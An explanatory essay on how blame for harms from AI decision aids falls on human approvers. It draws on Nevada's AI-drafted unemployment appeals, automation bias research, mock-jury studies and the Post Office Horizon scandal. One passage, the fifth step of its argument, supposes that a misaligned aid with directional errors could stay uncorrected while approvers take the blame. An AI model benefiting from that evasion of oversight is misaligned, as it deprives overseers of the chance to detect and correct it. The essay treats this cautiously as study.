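# Blame on human approvers and undetected faults in AI decision aids

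## Decision aids, approvers and the argument

A decision aid is a system that recommends, ranks or drafts a decision, which a person then approves, changes or rejects. Hospitals use such systems to mark suspect areas on scans, lenders to score applicants for credit, and employers to sort job applications. Many organisations that install one also have an approver, a member of staff who must consent before anyone acts on a recommendation and who answers for the action. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of research on general-purpose AI, uses the common term "human in the loop" for this arrangement, in which people keep the authority to decide by reviewing and approving actions before a system carries them out.

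An approved recommendation can cause harm, such as when a patient gets the wrong drug or a family loses income it was legally entitled to. The approver may have been careless, or the software may have given advice that almost any competent person would have accepted. These explanations call for different remedies. One argument holds that organisations too readily blame the approver's carelessness, and that faulty software stays in use as a result.

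### An example: unemployment appeals in Nevada

People in Nevada who dispute a decision on their unemployment benefits can appeal to a referee, a state employee who holds a hearing, takes evidence from all sides and writes a decision within 30 days. Since 2023, the state's employment agency has worked with Google on a tool that does much of the reading and writing. Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals* (2025) reports that hearings take place over Zoom and that the tool compares the transcript with earlier cases and state and federal law. It then gives the referee a recommended decision to verify.

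The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical* reports that officials expect the tool to produce a ruling in five minutes, compared with 10 minutes to several hours without it. Checking the draft can add 10 to 30 minutes, so a simple appeal might take longer with the tool. The savings come from complicated appeals, but a referee who reread the whole file before signing would use up much of the time saved.

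The contract requires the tool's rulings to be correct 90 per cent of the time, as judged by state workers, and officials want the true rate to be a little higher. At the contract's minimum, one draft in ten would be wrong, and the referee would have to catch and correct it. When staff tried the tool on old appeals, it sometimes cited the wrong Nevada law or missed information in the appeal documents. The agency's director, Christopher Sewell, said that both problems had gone by the time of the report. Missed information is harder to catch than a wrong citation, because a referee can look up a citation that appears in the draft but has to go back to the file to notice what was left out.

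The Nevada Department of Employment, Training and Rehabilitation gives a more favourable account in *Transforming Public Service* (2025), its entry for a government technology award, which credits the tool with cutting turnaround times by up to 75 per cent. Since The Nevada Independent later found that poor accuracy had delayed the launch, the figure probably describes trials or preparation time rather than decisions that reached claimants. The entry is more useful for its statement that referees retain "full authority and accountability for the final decision".

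### Approving and deciding

A referee who decides an appeal alone works from the evidence towards an answer, while one who approves a draft starts with an answer and looks for reasons to refuse it. Both sign the decision, but the draft has already settled which facts appear and which law applies. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) makes the general point that a person may remain responsible for the final decision while an AI system shapes their judgment by redistributing their attention and confidence.

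An approver who disagrees with a recommendation can override it by rejecting or changing it. *Article 14* of the European Union's AI Act requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system be able to disregard, override or reverse its output, or stop the system. This formal power may still have little effect. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that an overseer needs causal power over the system or its effects, enough knowledge of the situation, control over their own conduct, and intentions that fit the role. They warn of "pseudo-options", which seem to give a person influence but make no difference, such as a stop button that does not work.

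Sterz and colleagues hold that causal power, knowledge and self-control together make a person morally responsible. A Nevada referee has causal power because they can refuse to sign. Their knowledge depends on how long they spend with the file. Self-control includes the ability to keep paying attention, which a long queue of mostly correct drafts could wear down. By this standard, a referee who had no means of learning about a missing document would not be morally responsible for the error, regardless of the agency's rules on accountability.

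An approver also sees little of the system at a time. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) distinguish real-time oversight, in which someone checks single outputs, from systemic oversight, in which someone watches behaviour over many cases and can have the system redesigned or retrained. A referee who signs one appeal after another does real-time oversight. If one draft in fifty contained the same fault, the referee would see an occasional bad draft, and someone who saw the whole caseload would have to notice that the fault was recurring.

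### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice without enough checking. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) describes two kinds of resulting error in its summary of the research. People make errors of commission when they follow wrong advice, as a referee would by signing a draft that cites the wrong law. They make errors of omission when they miss a problem that the aid did not flag, such as the document missing from the draft. Researchers can measure errors of commission fairly directly by counting the cases in which a person abandons a correct first judgment to follow the machine's wrong advice, a method that *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) takes from an earlier review.

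It is less clear how strong the tendency is in ordinary work. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of automation bias in nine of the studies it reviewed and no evidence in four. Several of the nine used online workers who had reason to finish quickly and no stake in tasks such as judging whether a stranger would reoffend. Studies of experts doing work close to their own found much weaker evidence, or none. Appeals referees resemble these experts, but they also work to a deadline, and *Stuck on Suggestions* reports that studies disagree about how time pressure affects the bias.

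*Article 14* of the AI Act names automation bias and requires that overseers can remain aware of it, especially where a system recommends decisions for people to take. The legal study *Automation bias in the AI Act* objects that the Act concentrates on providers, the companies that supply the systems, and does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. If that is right, an approver's lapse can be partly caused by whoever designed the screen or set the workload.

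### What happens after an incident

An incident here is an event that caused harm or nearly did, and that an organisation could report or investigate. Official definitions are often narrower. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) explains that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development reserves the word for events in which an AI system led to actual harm, and calls a potentially harmful event a hazard. Near misses matter for decision aids because the tool has still produced a wrong draft even when a referee catches it and prevents the harm.

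After an incident is reported, an inquiry settles on a cause and the organisation makes corrections based on it. The AI Act prescribes much the same order for high-risk systems. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 73*, a provider must report a serious incident once it has established a causal link with its system, or the reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. The limit is ten days for a death, and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider must then investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. It must inform the authorities before any investigation that would alter the system in a way that might affect a later evaluation of the causes.

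Much depends on the judgment about cause. The European Commission's draft treats an AI system as a cause if the harm would not have occurred without it, and gives the example of a faulty analysis of a medical image that leads a doctor to a wrong diagnosis. But it excludes incidents that result from unexpected errors by users. A doctor who failed to question the faulty analysis might seem to fit both descriptions, and the outcome would then depend on whether the investigator thought a provider should have expected the lapse.

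The recorded cause is the one entered in the incident file, and it determines what the organisation corrects. Suppose a Nevada referee signs an AI-drafted decision that omits a medical certificate, and a claimant wrongly loses benefits. If the entry is "referee did not review all documents", the obvious correction is to remind the referee or provide more training. If it is "draft omitted a document", the correction falls to the people who maintain the tool. Both entries would be true, so to choose between them an investigator would want to know whether this was a machine-originated error, meaning a wrong decision that competent approvers would probably not have made without the recommendation.

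### The argument in five steps

The argument runs as follows.

1. When an approved recommendation causes harm, blame tends to settle on the approver.
2. That blame becomes the recorded cause.
3. A file of separate human errors hides what the errors share.
4. The flawed aid therefore stays in use uncorrected.
5. An aid whose errors favour one outcome could benefit from this, whether or not anyone intended it.

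Steps 1 and 2 are empirical claims. Step 1 concerns how managers, courts, colleagues and the public assign responsibility. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) gives the example of a medical chatbot that recommends a harmful medicine, after which people blame the nurse who failed to catch the mistake. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", someone who bears responsibility for a system's failure despite having had little control over it. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) describes an operator who approved a triage category without any means of checking it. Experiments and case records are needed to show how often this happens, and *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) is one attempt to test it by experiment. Step 2 is a separate claim about investigators' files, because the public may blame a person when the investigator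 has recorded the software as the cause.

Step 3 is an inference about what a set of records can reveal. If twelve referees each sign a draft from the tool that left out a medical certificate, and each file records only that the referee did not review all the documents, someone who reads all twelve files will conclude that twelve referees were inattentive. The inference depends on the files not including the tool's drafts. If they did, a reader could compare the drafts and see the same omission in all of them.

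Step 4 is also an inference, and it further assumes that the organisation has no other effective way of learning about the fault. Tests, audits, complaints and court cases can all expose faults, and Nevada's staff found two by running the tool on old appeals. But real cases can count for or against this step, because how long a particular flawed aid stayed in use, and why, are historical facts.

Step 5 is an inference about what could happen, and the most speculative part of the argument. It concerns directional error, which favours one kind of outcome more often than chance or the mix of cases explains. An example would be a drafting tool that, on a balanced set of appeals, wrongly refused benefits far more often than it wrongly granted them. The aid could "benefit" only in the sense that its errors would go on producing the favoured outcome because nobody corrected them. The errors might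 favour one outcome because of unrepresentative training data, a design that put savings first, or misalignment, meaning that the AI system pursues aims other than those its developers or users intend.

Some researchers define misalignment by a system's goals and others by its behaviour, as *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) notes, but all the definitions describe goals or behaviour that are unintended or undesirable from a human point of view. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines a malfunction as a system's failure to operate as its developer or user intended, so a tool can malfunction by citing the wrong law without pursuing any aim. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) warns against inferring misalignment from bad outcomes alone, since misalignment could then explain every failure, and recommends judging a system against intentions or other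 targets fixed in advance. On that view, a run of wrongful refusals would not by itself show that Nevada's tool, or any other, was misaligned.

Steps 1 to 4 can hold even if step 5 never occurs. A tool that cited the wrong law at random, and so wrongly granted about as many claims as it wrongly refused, would have no directional error and no hidden aim. Referees could still take the blame for its mistakes, the files could record their lapses, and the tool could stay in service with the fault uncorrected. Step 5, however, depends on the earlier steps. If investigators routinely traced wrong refusals back to the draft, the referee's signature would not help an aid that leaned towards refusal.

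## Blame placed on the approver

Step 1 of the argument is that the approver tends to be blamed for a recommendation they approved. The idea comes from accidents in aviation and nuclear power, where people supervised automated machinery long before AI decision aids were sold. Several teams have since tested it by asking people to assign blame in invented cases. Their results support it in some situations and contradict it in others.

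### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) takes its name from the part of a car that collapses in a crash to absorb the force and protect the driver. A moral crumple zone instead protects the technology at the expense of the nearest operator.

One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. Two maintenance workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally stopped the flow of cooling water. The reactor shut itself down as designed, but a relief valve stuck open and water drained from the core. Backup pipes could not replace it because someone had left valves closed after a routine test two days earlier, and nothing in the control room showed this. The operators also had no direct gauge for the cooling water, so they judged its level from another tank. That tank stayed full throughout, so they concluded that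 there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. More than a third of the core melted.

Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but she argues that they received a disproportionate share of the blame. Within two weeks of the accident, a front-page headline in the Los Angeles Times blamed it primarily on human error, and an Associated Press report mentioned the poor design of control rooms only at the end. The plant's managers had known about trouble with the clogged pipe for weeks and had chosen not to shut the reactor down. A presidential commission found systemic problems at the plant, but it also wrote that the accident would have been minor except for human failures.

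Her other main case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 on its way from Brazil to France, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, so the autopilot disconnected and the plane lost its automatic protection against stalling. A junior pilot pulled the nose up when he should have pushed it down. The stall warning then misled the crew. It stopped once the nose was so high that the computer rejected the reading as invalid, and it started again whenever a pilot began to lower the nose. The French investigators listed system feedback, training and the crew's responses among the causes. American news reports led with the pilots' role. CNN mentioned only in the second half of its story that Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun to replace the sensors, though not yet on this aircraft.

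Elish traces part of the blame to the way regulators certify autopilots. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. By that standard, the autopilot on Flight 447 had not malfunctioned, which left the pilots as the only part of the system that could have failed. Similarly, if the supplier's manual for a decision aid says that the tool only advises and that a person must check its output, a wrong recommendation may not count as a malfunction.

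Two famous accidents cannot show how often this happens, and Elish gives a counterexample. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents, and the press blamed the computer. She points to two differences. The Therac-25 accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when inquiries had already found the manufacturer at fault. The technicians also could not have known about the malfunction except from patients who reported pain. She therefore expects moral crumple zones mostly after sudden, highly publicised accidents in which the operator seems to have had a chance to act. A wrongly refused benefit claim would usually lack the publicity, but its approver would always seem to have had a chance to act, because the job is to say yes or no.

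### Scapegoats, liability sinks and deserved blame

A scapegoater knowingly shifts blame onto someone else, as when a manager blames a clerk to protect a software contract. A moral crumple zone can form without any such intention. Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023) suggest in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* that this happens because the operator's failure to step in is the cause observers see most easily, and the operator's job was to be the last safeguard. An honest investigator could therefore reach the same unfair conclusion as a dishonest one, and replacing the investigator would not help.

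Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024) describe a related legal idea, the "liability sink", in *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence*. They compare the doctor who approves an AI system's recommendation to a heat sink, which draws unwanted heat out of a machine. They argue that a harmed patient in England or Wales would probably sue the doctor, because a negligence claim needs less evidence than a product liability claim against the software company. A product liability claim requires the patient to identify and prove a defect in an opaque system, and the Consumer Protection Act 1987 appears not to treat software as a product unless it comes with hardware. The hospital normally pays for a doctor's negligence, because employers are legally liable for their employees, but only once the doctor's fault has been established.

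This matters even if the doctor never pays damages. *Artificial intelligence in clinical decision‐making* argues that software companies that face no liability for wrong outputs have no incentive to improve their systems beyond what profit requires. It also considers the opposing view, that the clinician makes the final decision and rightly bears the responsibility. That view is at least sometimes correct. An approver who had the file and an hour to read it, but signed without reading, is neither a scapegoat nor a crumple zone, and a legal finding against them may be fair.

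### Three conditions for fair blame

Porter and colleagues start from two traditional conditions for deserved blame. The person must have been able to foresee the consequences and, in practice, to act differently. They add that the duties of a role must be achievable, and call it unrealistic to expect a driver to take over instantly from an automated car. For an approver, these conditions mean having control over the outcome, access to the relevant information and time to use it. An organisation can provide an override button and a complete file, but still set a pace that makes both useless. Even an approver who had enough control, information and time deserves blame only for falling short of reasonable care, since careful people also make wrong decisions.

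The death of Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, is a hard case because the operator was careless and the machine was faulty. On 18 March 2018 a Volvo running Uber's self-driving software struck and killed her as she crossed a road with her bicycle. The safety driver was supposed to monitor the system and take over in an emergency, but video showed her looking down until moments before the impact. Elish recounts that the police chief soon said Uber was probably not at fault and did not rule out charges against the driver. Two months later the US National Transportation Safety Board reported in its preliminary findings that the system had failed to recognise Herzberg as a pedestrian. Uber's software had also disabled the Volvo's own automatic braking, which would probably have stopped the car in time.

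A grand jury indicted the driver for negligent homicide, and she later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Porter and colleagues consider her certainly negligent but object that she alone carried criminal liability, since prosecutors did not charge Uber's self-driving unit.

The three conditions help explain why both parts of that judgment can be right. The driver had control, because she could have braked. She also had the road in front of her, although it matters what she was looking at. Elish mentions reports that she may have been streaming media on her phone, but also the possibility that she was looking at the touchscreen used to monitor the car, in which case the job itself would have taken her eyes off the road. If she had been watching the road, she would have had more time to react. So it is fair to blame her. But whoever disabled the automatic braking also had control, knew what they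 were disabling and had far longer to think about it, so it is unfair that only she faced charges.

It is also unclear how much attention anyone can pay to a car that mostly drives itself. In *Fumble! Anti-Human Bias in the Wake of Socio-Technical System Failures*, Avery writes that research has found complacency, inattention, loss of skill and too much trust in the machine among people who must take over from machines. These problems excuse some drifting of attention, but they would not excuse a decision to watch a television programme.

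Suppose that an agency gave its benefits referees 20 seconds to sign or reject each AI-drafted decision, with the full file one click away. The referees would have formal control and access to the information, but not the time to read it. It would be unfair to blame a referee for missing a medical certificate on page 40, although it might be fair to blame them for signing a draft with the wrong claimant's name at the top. A referee who had an hour and spent 20 seconds would be in the Tempe driver's position. An investigator couldn't tell the two cases apart from the signature alone. Lawton and colleagues give an extreme real example of too little time. In many Tesla collisions, the Autopilot system gave up control less than a second before the first impact.

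### How observers divide blame

Observers do not necessarily apply these conditions. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2018), in *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents*, tested how people divide blame when a car kills a pedestrian. In their main study, 786 Americans recruited online read about a car with a main driver and a second driver who was meant to correct the main driver's mistakes. Either driver could be a person or a machine. In one story, only the second driver erred, by overriding the main driver's correct steering and swerving into a pedestrian. In the other, both erred, because the main driver failed to avoid a pedestrian and the second driver failed to step in. Participants rated each driver's blame and causal responsibility from 0 to 100, and the researchers combined the two ratings.

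| Main driver | Second driver | Who erred | Rating of the human | Rating of the machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | Human | Both | 73 | 57 |
| Human | Machine | Both | 78 | 53 |
| Machine | Human | Human only | 87 | 16 |
| Human | Machine | Machine only | 19 | 84 |

When only one driver erred, participants blamed that driver, whether it was a person or a machine. When a person and a machine shared a car and both erred, participants blamed the person more. This gap arose because they blamed the machine less when it shared the car with a person, not because they blamed the person more. When both drivers erred, people who shared a car with another person got blame scores of about 74 each, much the same as people who shared with a machine. Machines got about 68 when they shared with another machine and much less when they shared with a person.

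A second study, with 779 participants, also included a fully autonomous car and found the same thing. The car or its maker received a blame rating of 76 for failing to avoid the pedestrian when the car was fully autonomous, but only 60 when a human was supposed to be supervising. Participants rated the human and the machine as equally competent, so low expectations of machines do not explain the lower rating. In a third study, with 973 participants, the car had to hit either one pedestrian or five. Whether the driver was human did not significantly affect blame in these dilemmas, so the effect seems to occur only when there is a clear mistake.

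The discount in the machine's blame matters for decision aids because an approver's job is to catch the aid's mistakes, so whenever a wrong recommendation gets through, both the machine and the person will appear to have erred. Awad and colleagues found the discount in that situation. They worry that juries would let manufacturers off too lightly and so put too little pressure on them to improve their cars. They cite a real example, the first fatal crash of a Tesla on Autopilot, in 2016, after which the press spread an unfounded rumour that the driver had been watching a Harry Potter film. But one crash is weak support, and the participants were reading short invented stories in 2017, without lawyers, evidence or jury deliberation.

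Avery's experiments are closer to office work. He asked people eligible for jury service to assign fault for either a crash in a semi-autonomous car or a racially biased bail decision by a judge who had used an algorithm. In both cases, the machine handed the decision to a person before the harm occurred. Participants put most of the fault on the person, ahead of the machine, its developers and the company responsible for it, even when circumstances probably prevented the person from meeting any reasonable standard of care. Avery calls this "fumble bias". He found it whether he asked about blame, cause or legal liability.

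When one human handed over to another, participants divided the fault equally, so the handover alone does not explain the result. Avery found that participants assigned more fault to whichever party they saw as more capable of moral choice. That would explain why a machine receives little blame, but it is less clear why its developers do, since they are people too. Perhaps it is because they are further from the event. In a final study, teaching participants about the problems of handovers seemed to correct part of the bias, though Avery says this needs more research.

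Other evidence suggests that people sometimes blame the machine more. Participants in Awad's main study gave the machine 84 and the human 19 when the car wrongly overrode a driver who was steering correctly. People would probably respond similarly to a decision aid that acted without asking the approver or after the approver had refused. Participants also put most of the blame on the fully autonomous car for its own mistakes. Awad and colleagues mention a real murder in San Francisco after which public attention focused on the algorithm used in bail decisions rather than on the judge, which is hard to reconcile with Avery's bail experiment. The algorithm was new and controversial, which may have drawn more attention than a familiar tool would get. *Human Biases Preventing The Widespread Adoption Of Self-Driving Cars* (2021) reports a clear tendency to blame the machine driver more than the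 human, but also states that people blame a human in the loop more than a machine in the loop, so it is weak evidence for either side.

Together, the experiments suggest that people blame the machine or its maker when only the machine errs or when nobody was there to catch the error, and shift blame towards the person when someone was there to catch it. This supports Step 1 fairly well for decision aids that need approval, at least as a claim about first reactions. A trial or an investigation has more time and more facts, as the Therac-25 inquiries did.

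### How overseers judge their own responsibility

The person who supervises a system may not share the observers' view. In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 people monitored a simulated delivery drone through ten critical situations, such as bad weather. Each time, participants saw six possible actions and had up to seven seconds to choose one or reject them all. An AI system greyed out the options it classed as unsafe, leaving six, four, two or one, depending on the group. Participants then rated their own moral responsibility and that of the AI and its developer.

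Participants with only one available action felt less responsible than each of the other groups, and felt they had known less and contributed less to the crash. Having two, four or six options made no significant difference. The single-option group also made the best decisions, because the AI always kept the right answer available. Participants rejected every option in fewer than 2% of decisions.

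A person who can only accept or refuse one action is much like an approver with a single draft to sign. If the finding carries over, approvers may feel that the decision is hardly theirs, while Avery's jurors would hold them mainly at fault. Faas and colleagues used a simulation with no real consequences, and their participants were not professional overseers. Professionals might feel more strongly that the decision is theirs.

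In the last of the ten situations, every available action led to a crash, yet people who had at least two options felt more responsible than those who had one. Earlier crashes that were the participants' own fault may have influenced their answers. But people seem to feel responsible when they only appear to have a choice, as well as when they have real control, so an approver's feeling of guilt is poor evidence about who or what caused the harm.

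### The cost of disagreeing

An approver may attract more blame for rejecting the aid's advice than for following it. Radiology provides the clearest test, because an AI system can examine the same scan as the radiologist and leave a record of what it found.

Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which people judged a hypothetical malpractice case. 2 Minute Medicine's *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence* reports that the participants were 1,334 US adults. They saw radiologists as more culpable for missing an abnormality if the AI had found it. The lead author, Michael Bernstein, warned that missing an abnormality the AI had found could be worse for a radiologist than missing it with no AI. Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical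 liability perception* adds that participants were less likely to find the radiologist liable when the radiologist had agreed with the AI, which in a case about a missed abnormality means both had missed it.

Some of this blame is reasonable, since a radiologist who dismisses a correct warning has had a better chance to find the abnormality than one who received no warning. How much better depends on how often the warnings are false. If nine in ten of a system's alerts are wrong, a careful radiologist will dismiss most of them and occasionally dismiss a correct one. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reports that participants acting as jurors judged the radiologist less severely when they learned the AI's error rates. Their harshness therefore came partly from not knowing how reliable the AI was.

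How the work is organised also matters. Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* describes a follow-up by the same team in which nearly 300 mock jurors considered a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. The results favoured a "double-read" workflow, although the trade journal AJMC (2026) notes that nobody yet knows whether this would reduce liability when the AI also misses the abnormality.

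Treatment decisions show a similar pattern. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) ran an experiment with 2,000 American adults in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, and Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated and extended it in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*. Participants read about a doctor who consults a hospital's AI tool about chemotherapy for a woman with ovarian cancer. The tool recommends a standard or a nonstandard dose, the doctor accepts or rejects the advice, and the patient is harmed in every version. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 whether other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision.

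When the tool recommended the standard dose, 1,202 American laypeople rated accepting the advice as more reasonable than refusing it, with averages of 5.45 and 4.74. The averages were 5.24 and 4.73 for 1,358 German laypeople, and 6.03 and 5.31 for 248 German physicians. The researchers included physicians because German courts rely heavily on medical experts. When the tool recommended a nonstandard dose, all three groups judged accepting and refusing about equally reasonable.

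A doctor who refuses standard advice also departs from standard care, so the lower rating may have nothing to do with AI. Comparing doctors who gave the same dose separates the two explanations. American participants rated doctors who used the nonstandard dose 5.16 when they followed the tool's advice and 4.74 when they went against it. For the standard dose, the ratings were 5.45 and 5.03. Following the tool's advice raised ratings by about 0.4 points at either dose. The effect was less consistent in Germany, where it appeared only for the standard dose among laypeople and only for the nonstandard dose among physicians. Every average was above the middle of the scale, so the penalty for disagreeing with the tool was mild.

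Even a mild penalty could change what approvers do. Let q be an approver's estimate of the chance that a recommendation is wrong, A the blame for approving a wrong one and B the blame for overriding a right one. The expected blame is qA for approving and (1 − q)B for overriding, so an approver who wanted only to avoid blame would override when q was greater than B/(A + B). If A and B were equal, the approver would override whenever the recommendation was more likely wrong than right. If B were twice A, the approver would override only when more than two-thirds sure that the recommendation was wrong, so a benefits referee who was 60 per cent sure that a draft was wrong would still sign it.

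The experiments do not give values for A and B, and most approvers care about more than blame, but some evidently do think about it. In *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence*, psychiatrists worried about the legal risk of acting against an AI system's recommendation, and one said that a patient's suicide would still be the psychiatrist's fault if the psychiatrist had simply trusted the machine. Someone who expects blame either way might prefer not to use the tool, and Lawton and colleagues expect many clinicians to turn it off. Few people can do that if their employer requires them to approve its output. Whether the threat of blame also makes approvers check more carefully is a separate question.

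Approvers have the strongest incentive to agree with recommendations that look ordinary, since Tacconelli and colleagues found no penalty for refusing unusual ones. They would therefore be least likely to resist wrong advice that looked ordinary. Their agreement would also not move the blame to the software. Tacconelli's participants judged only the doctor, and deciding that the doctor acted reasonably does not settle whether anyone will ask why the advice was wrong.

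## Software faults blamed on users: Horizon and the 737 MAX

Steps 3 and 4 of the argument are easiest to test in cases where someone eventually proved that the software was at fault. Two well-documented cases are Horizon, the accounting system in British post offices, and MCAS, flight control software on the Boeing 737 MAX. Neither was AI. Horizon added up transactions, and MCAS moved part of the aircraft's tail when a sensor reading passed a set limit.

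Horizon and the 737 MAX still bear on the argument, because steps 3 and 4 concern what organisations do with records of failure. A failure recorded as "user error" may be due to a coding mistake as easily as to a badly trained model. Horizon is closer to a decision aid, since a branch manager had to approve the accounts it produced. MCAS acted without the pilots' approval, and they had to notice what it had done and undo it. Both cases are famous because the faults were discovered, so they cannot show how many similar faults were never found.

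### Signing Horizon's accounts

The Post Office began installing Horizon in 1999, in about 14,000 branches according to Computer Weekly's *Post Office Horizon scandal explained*. Fujitsu, a Japanese technology company, supplied and ran the system. Most branches belonged to postmasters, who were contractors and often ran the post office counter inside their own shop.

*Judgment (No.6) "Horizon Issues"* (Fraser, 2019), from the High Court case that about 555 postmasters brought against the Post Office, describes how Post Office branches balanced their books. At the end of each trading period of four or five weeks, Horizon calculated how much cash and stock the branch should have, based on what it had started with and every transaction since. The postmaster then counted what was actually there. If the count was lower than Horizon's figure, the branch had a shortfall.

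A shortfall could mean that someone had taken money or made a mistake at the counter, or that Horizon's figure was too high. If the software recorded a £2,000 cash delivery twice, the branch would seem £2,000 short although no money was missing, and the postmaster could not tell this apart from a theft by an assistant.

Postmasters could pay a shortfall themselves or "settle centrally", which recorded the amount as a debt to the Post Office. The screen had no option for disputing the figure, so a postmaster who disagreed had to ring a helpline. Postmasters also had to complete the account to move on to the next trading period. Refusing to sign meant closing the counter, so it was close to what Sterz and colleagues call a pseudo-option.

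Many postmasters have testified that the helpline told them nobody else was having this trouble. They had no easy way to check, because each saw only one branch.

### Shortfalls treated as theft or carelessness

In the 2019 trial, the Post Office attributed shortfalls to carelessness, fault or crime by the postmasters. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025), a public inquiry chaired by the retired judge Sir Wyn Williams, found that in very many cases the Post Office made postmasters pay for losses that did not exist. It accepted that postmasters and their staff no doubt caused some shortfalls by mistake.

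From 2000 to 2013 the Post Office also prosecuted postmasters and branch staff in England and Wales, using Horizon's figures as evidence that money was missing. Public prosecutors did the same in Scotland and Northern Ireland. The inquiry estimates that courts across the United Kingdom convicted about 1,000 people in cases that relied on Horizon, and that another 50 to 60 were prosecuted but not convicted. It says precise numbers are hard to establish, and other counts are lower. Rowe's *Police 'focussing on 15 suspects' in Post Office Horizon scandal probe* reports more than 700 convictions of branch managers between 1999 and 2015.

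Prosecutors often charged theft together with false accounting, which covered signing accounts known to be wrong. Williams has little doubt that many lawyers advised clients to plead guilty to false accounting, because a theft conviction would probably have meant prison. A postmaster who had signed a figure they didn't believe, in order to open the next morning, could not easily reject that advice. The guilty plea then seemed to confirm the Post Office's suspicion. Anyone who later read the file would have found a shortfall, a signature and an admission, and no reason to ask about the software.

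About 10,000 people were eligible for compensation when the inquiry published its first volume in July 2025. Families attributed 13 suicides to Horizon. Williams did not have the medical evidence to confirm the link but considers it a real possibility. By 30 September 2026 the compensation schemes had paid about £1.73 billion to more than 14,000 claimants, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals*.

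### What the supplier's records contained

According to step 3, a file of separate human errors hides what the errors have in common. The Post Office's branch files fit that description, but Fujitsu's records sorted problems by what the software had done. Its engineers kept a Known Error Log, which described faults they had met before, and documents called PEAKs, which tracked the work on each problem from first report to closure. Some of these records also noted the effect on a branch's money.

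One PEAK from the summer of 2000 concerns a branch where Horizon showed £18,500 more in payments than in receipts. The postmistress had transferred £9,250 out of one counter while that counter was closing its accounts for the period. Horizon should have blocked the transfer, but it recorded the cash as leaving the first counter in one accounting period and reaching two others in the period before, so the error was twice the sum transferred. She accepted a discrepancy of £9,250 to close her books. Fujitsu later changed the code. The Post Office argued that the errors cancelled out and the branch lost nothing, but Fraser classed the fault as one that could affect branch accounts.

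Fujitsu was slower to deal with a related fault, recorded in a PEAK that ran from July 1999 to February 2002. An engineer wrote in July 2001 that it was clearly a bug in another supplier's code. The file was nevertheless closed under the heading "Administrative Response", and according to its last entry the postmaster had left the Post Office years earlier. Fraser found other PEAKs in which engineers had ruled out user error and then closed the file under a misleading code. A count of the closure codes would therefore have given the wrong figure for how often Horizon failed.

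Fujitsu's staff sometimes debated whether to tell the Post Office or the postmasters about bugs. Fraser saw no sign in the trial documents that they routinely told the affected postmasters. In February 2006 one engineer wrote of a fault that "this bug has been around for years".

Steps 3 and 4 therefore need correcting. On step 3, branch files did hide the shared cause from postmasters, their lawyers and the courts, but the people who maintained the software could see a good deal of it. On step 4, Fujitsu fixed many bugs, and the two technical experts at the trial estimated between 19 and 25 changes to Horizon a week. But the records of the people whom the Post Office had already blamed stayed uncorrected. When an organisation repairs a fault but leaves such records unchanged, the next person to report a shortfall meets the same disbelief.

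### The presumption that computers work correctly

English courts presume that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it was not. Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required prosecutors who relied on a computer record to show that the computer had been operating properly. Parliament repealed the section as Horizon was spreading through Post Office branches, partly because the requirement was a burden in cases where nobody seriously doubted the computer.

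The presumption does little harm when both sides can examine the machine, but postmasters could not examine Horizon. To challenge its figures, a defendant needed evidence of a fault, and the best evidence was in Fujitsu's records. Marshall (2020), in *English law's evidential presumption that computer systems are reliable*, argues that the courts convicted on a false presumption, which defendants could not rebut because the Post Office did not disclose the error records until 2019. In 2018 the Post Office had already released most of the error log it produced for the trial, but all the disputed convictions came before then.

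In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice called for evidence on reforming the presumption, which stayed in force while the ministry considered the replies. Returning to the old requirement would burden many ordinary prosecutions, which now rely on text messages, card payments and camera footage. A narrower reform could apply only where a computer's own calculation is the main proof that a crime took place. That would cover Horizon's shortfalls and a decision aid's finding that a claimant had committed fraud.

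### How Horizon's faults came out

Postmasters complained about Horizon almost as soon as it arrived. In May 2009 the trade magazine Computer Weekly published the stories of seven of them, and later that year postmasters formed a campaign group, the Justice for Subpostmasters Alliance. The Post Office later brought in Second Sight, an independent firm of forensic accountants. According to Computer Weekly's *Former Post Office legal boss referred to disciplinary council*, the Post Office dismissed Second Sight in 2015, ended a mediation scheme for postmasters, and then spent more than £100 million of public money resisting the postmasters' claim in the High Court.

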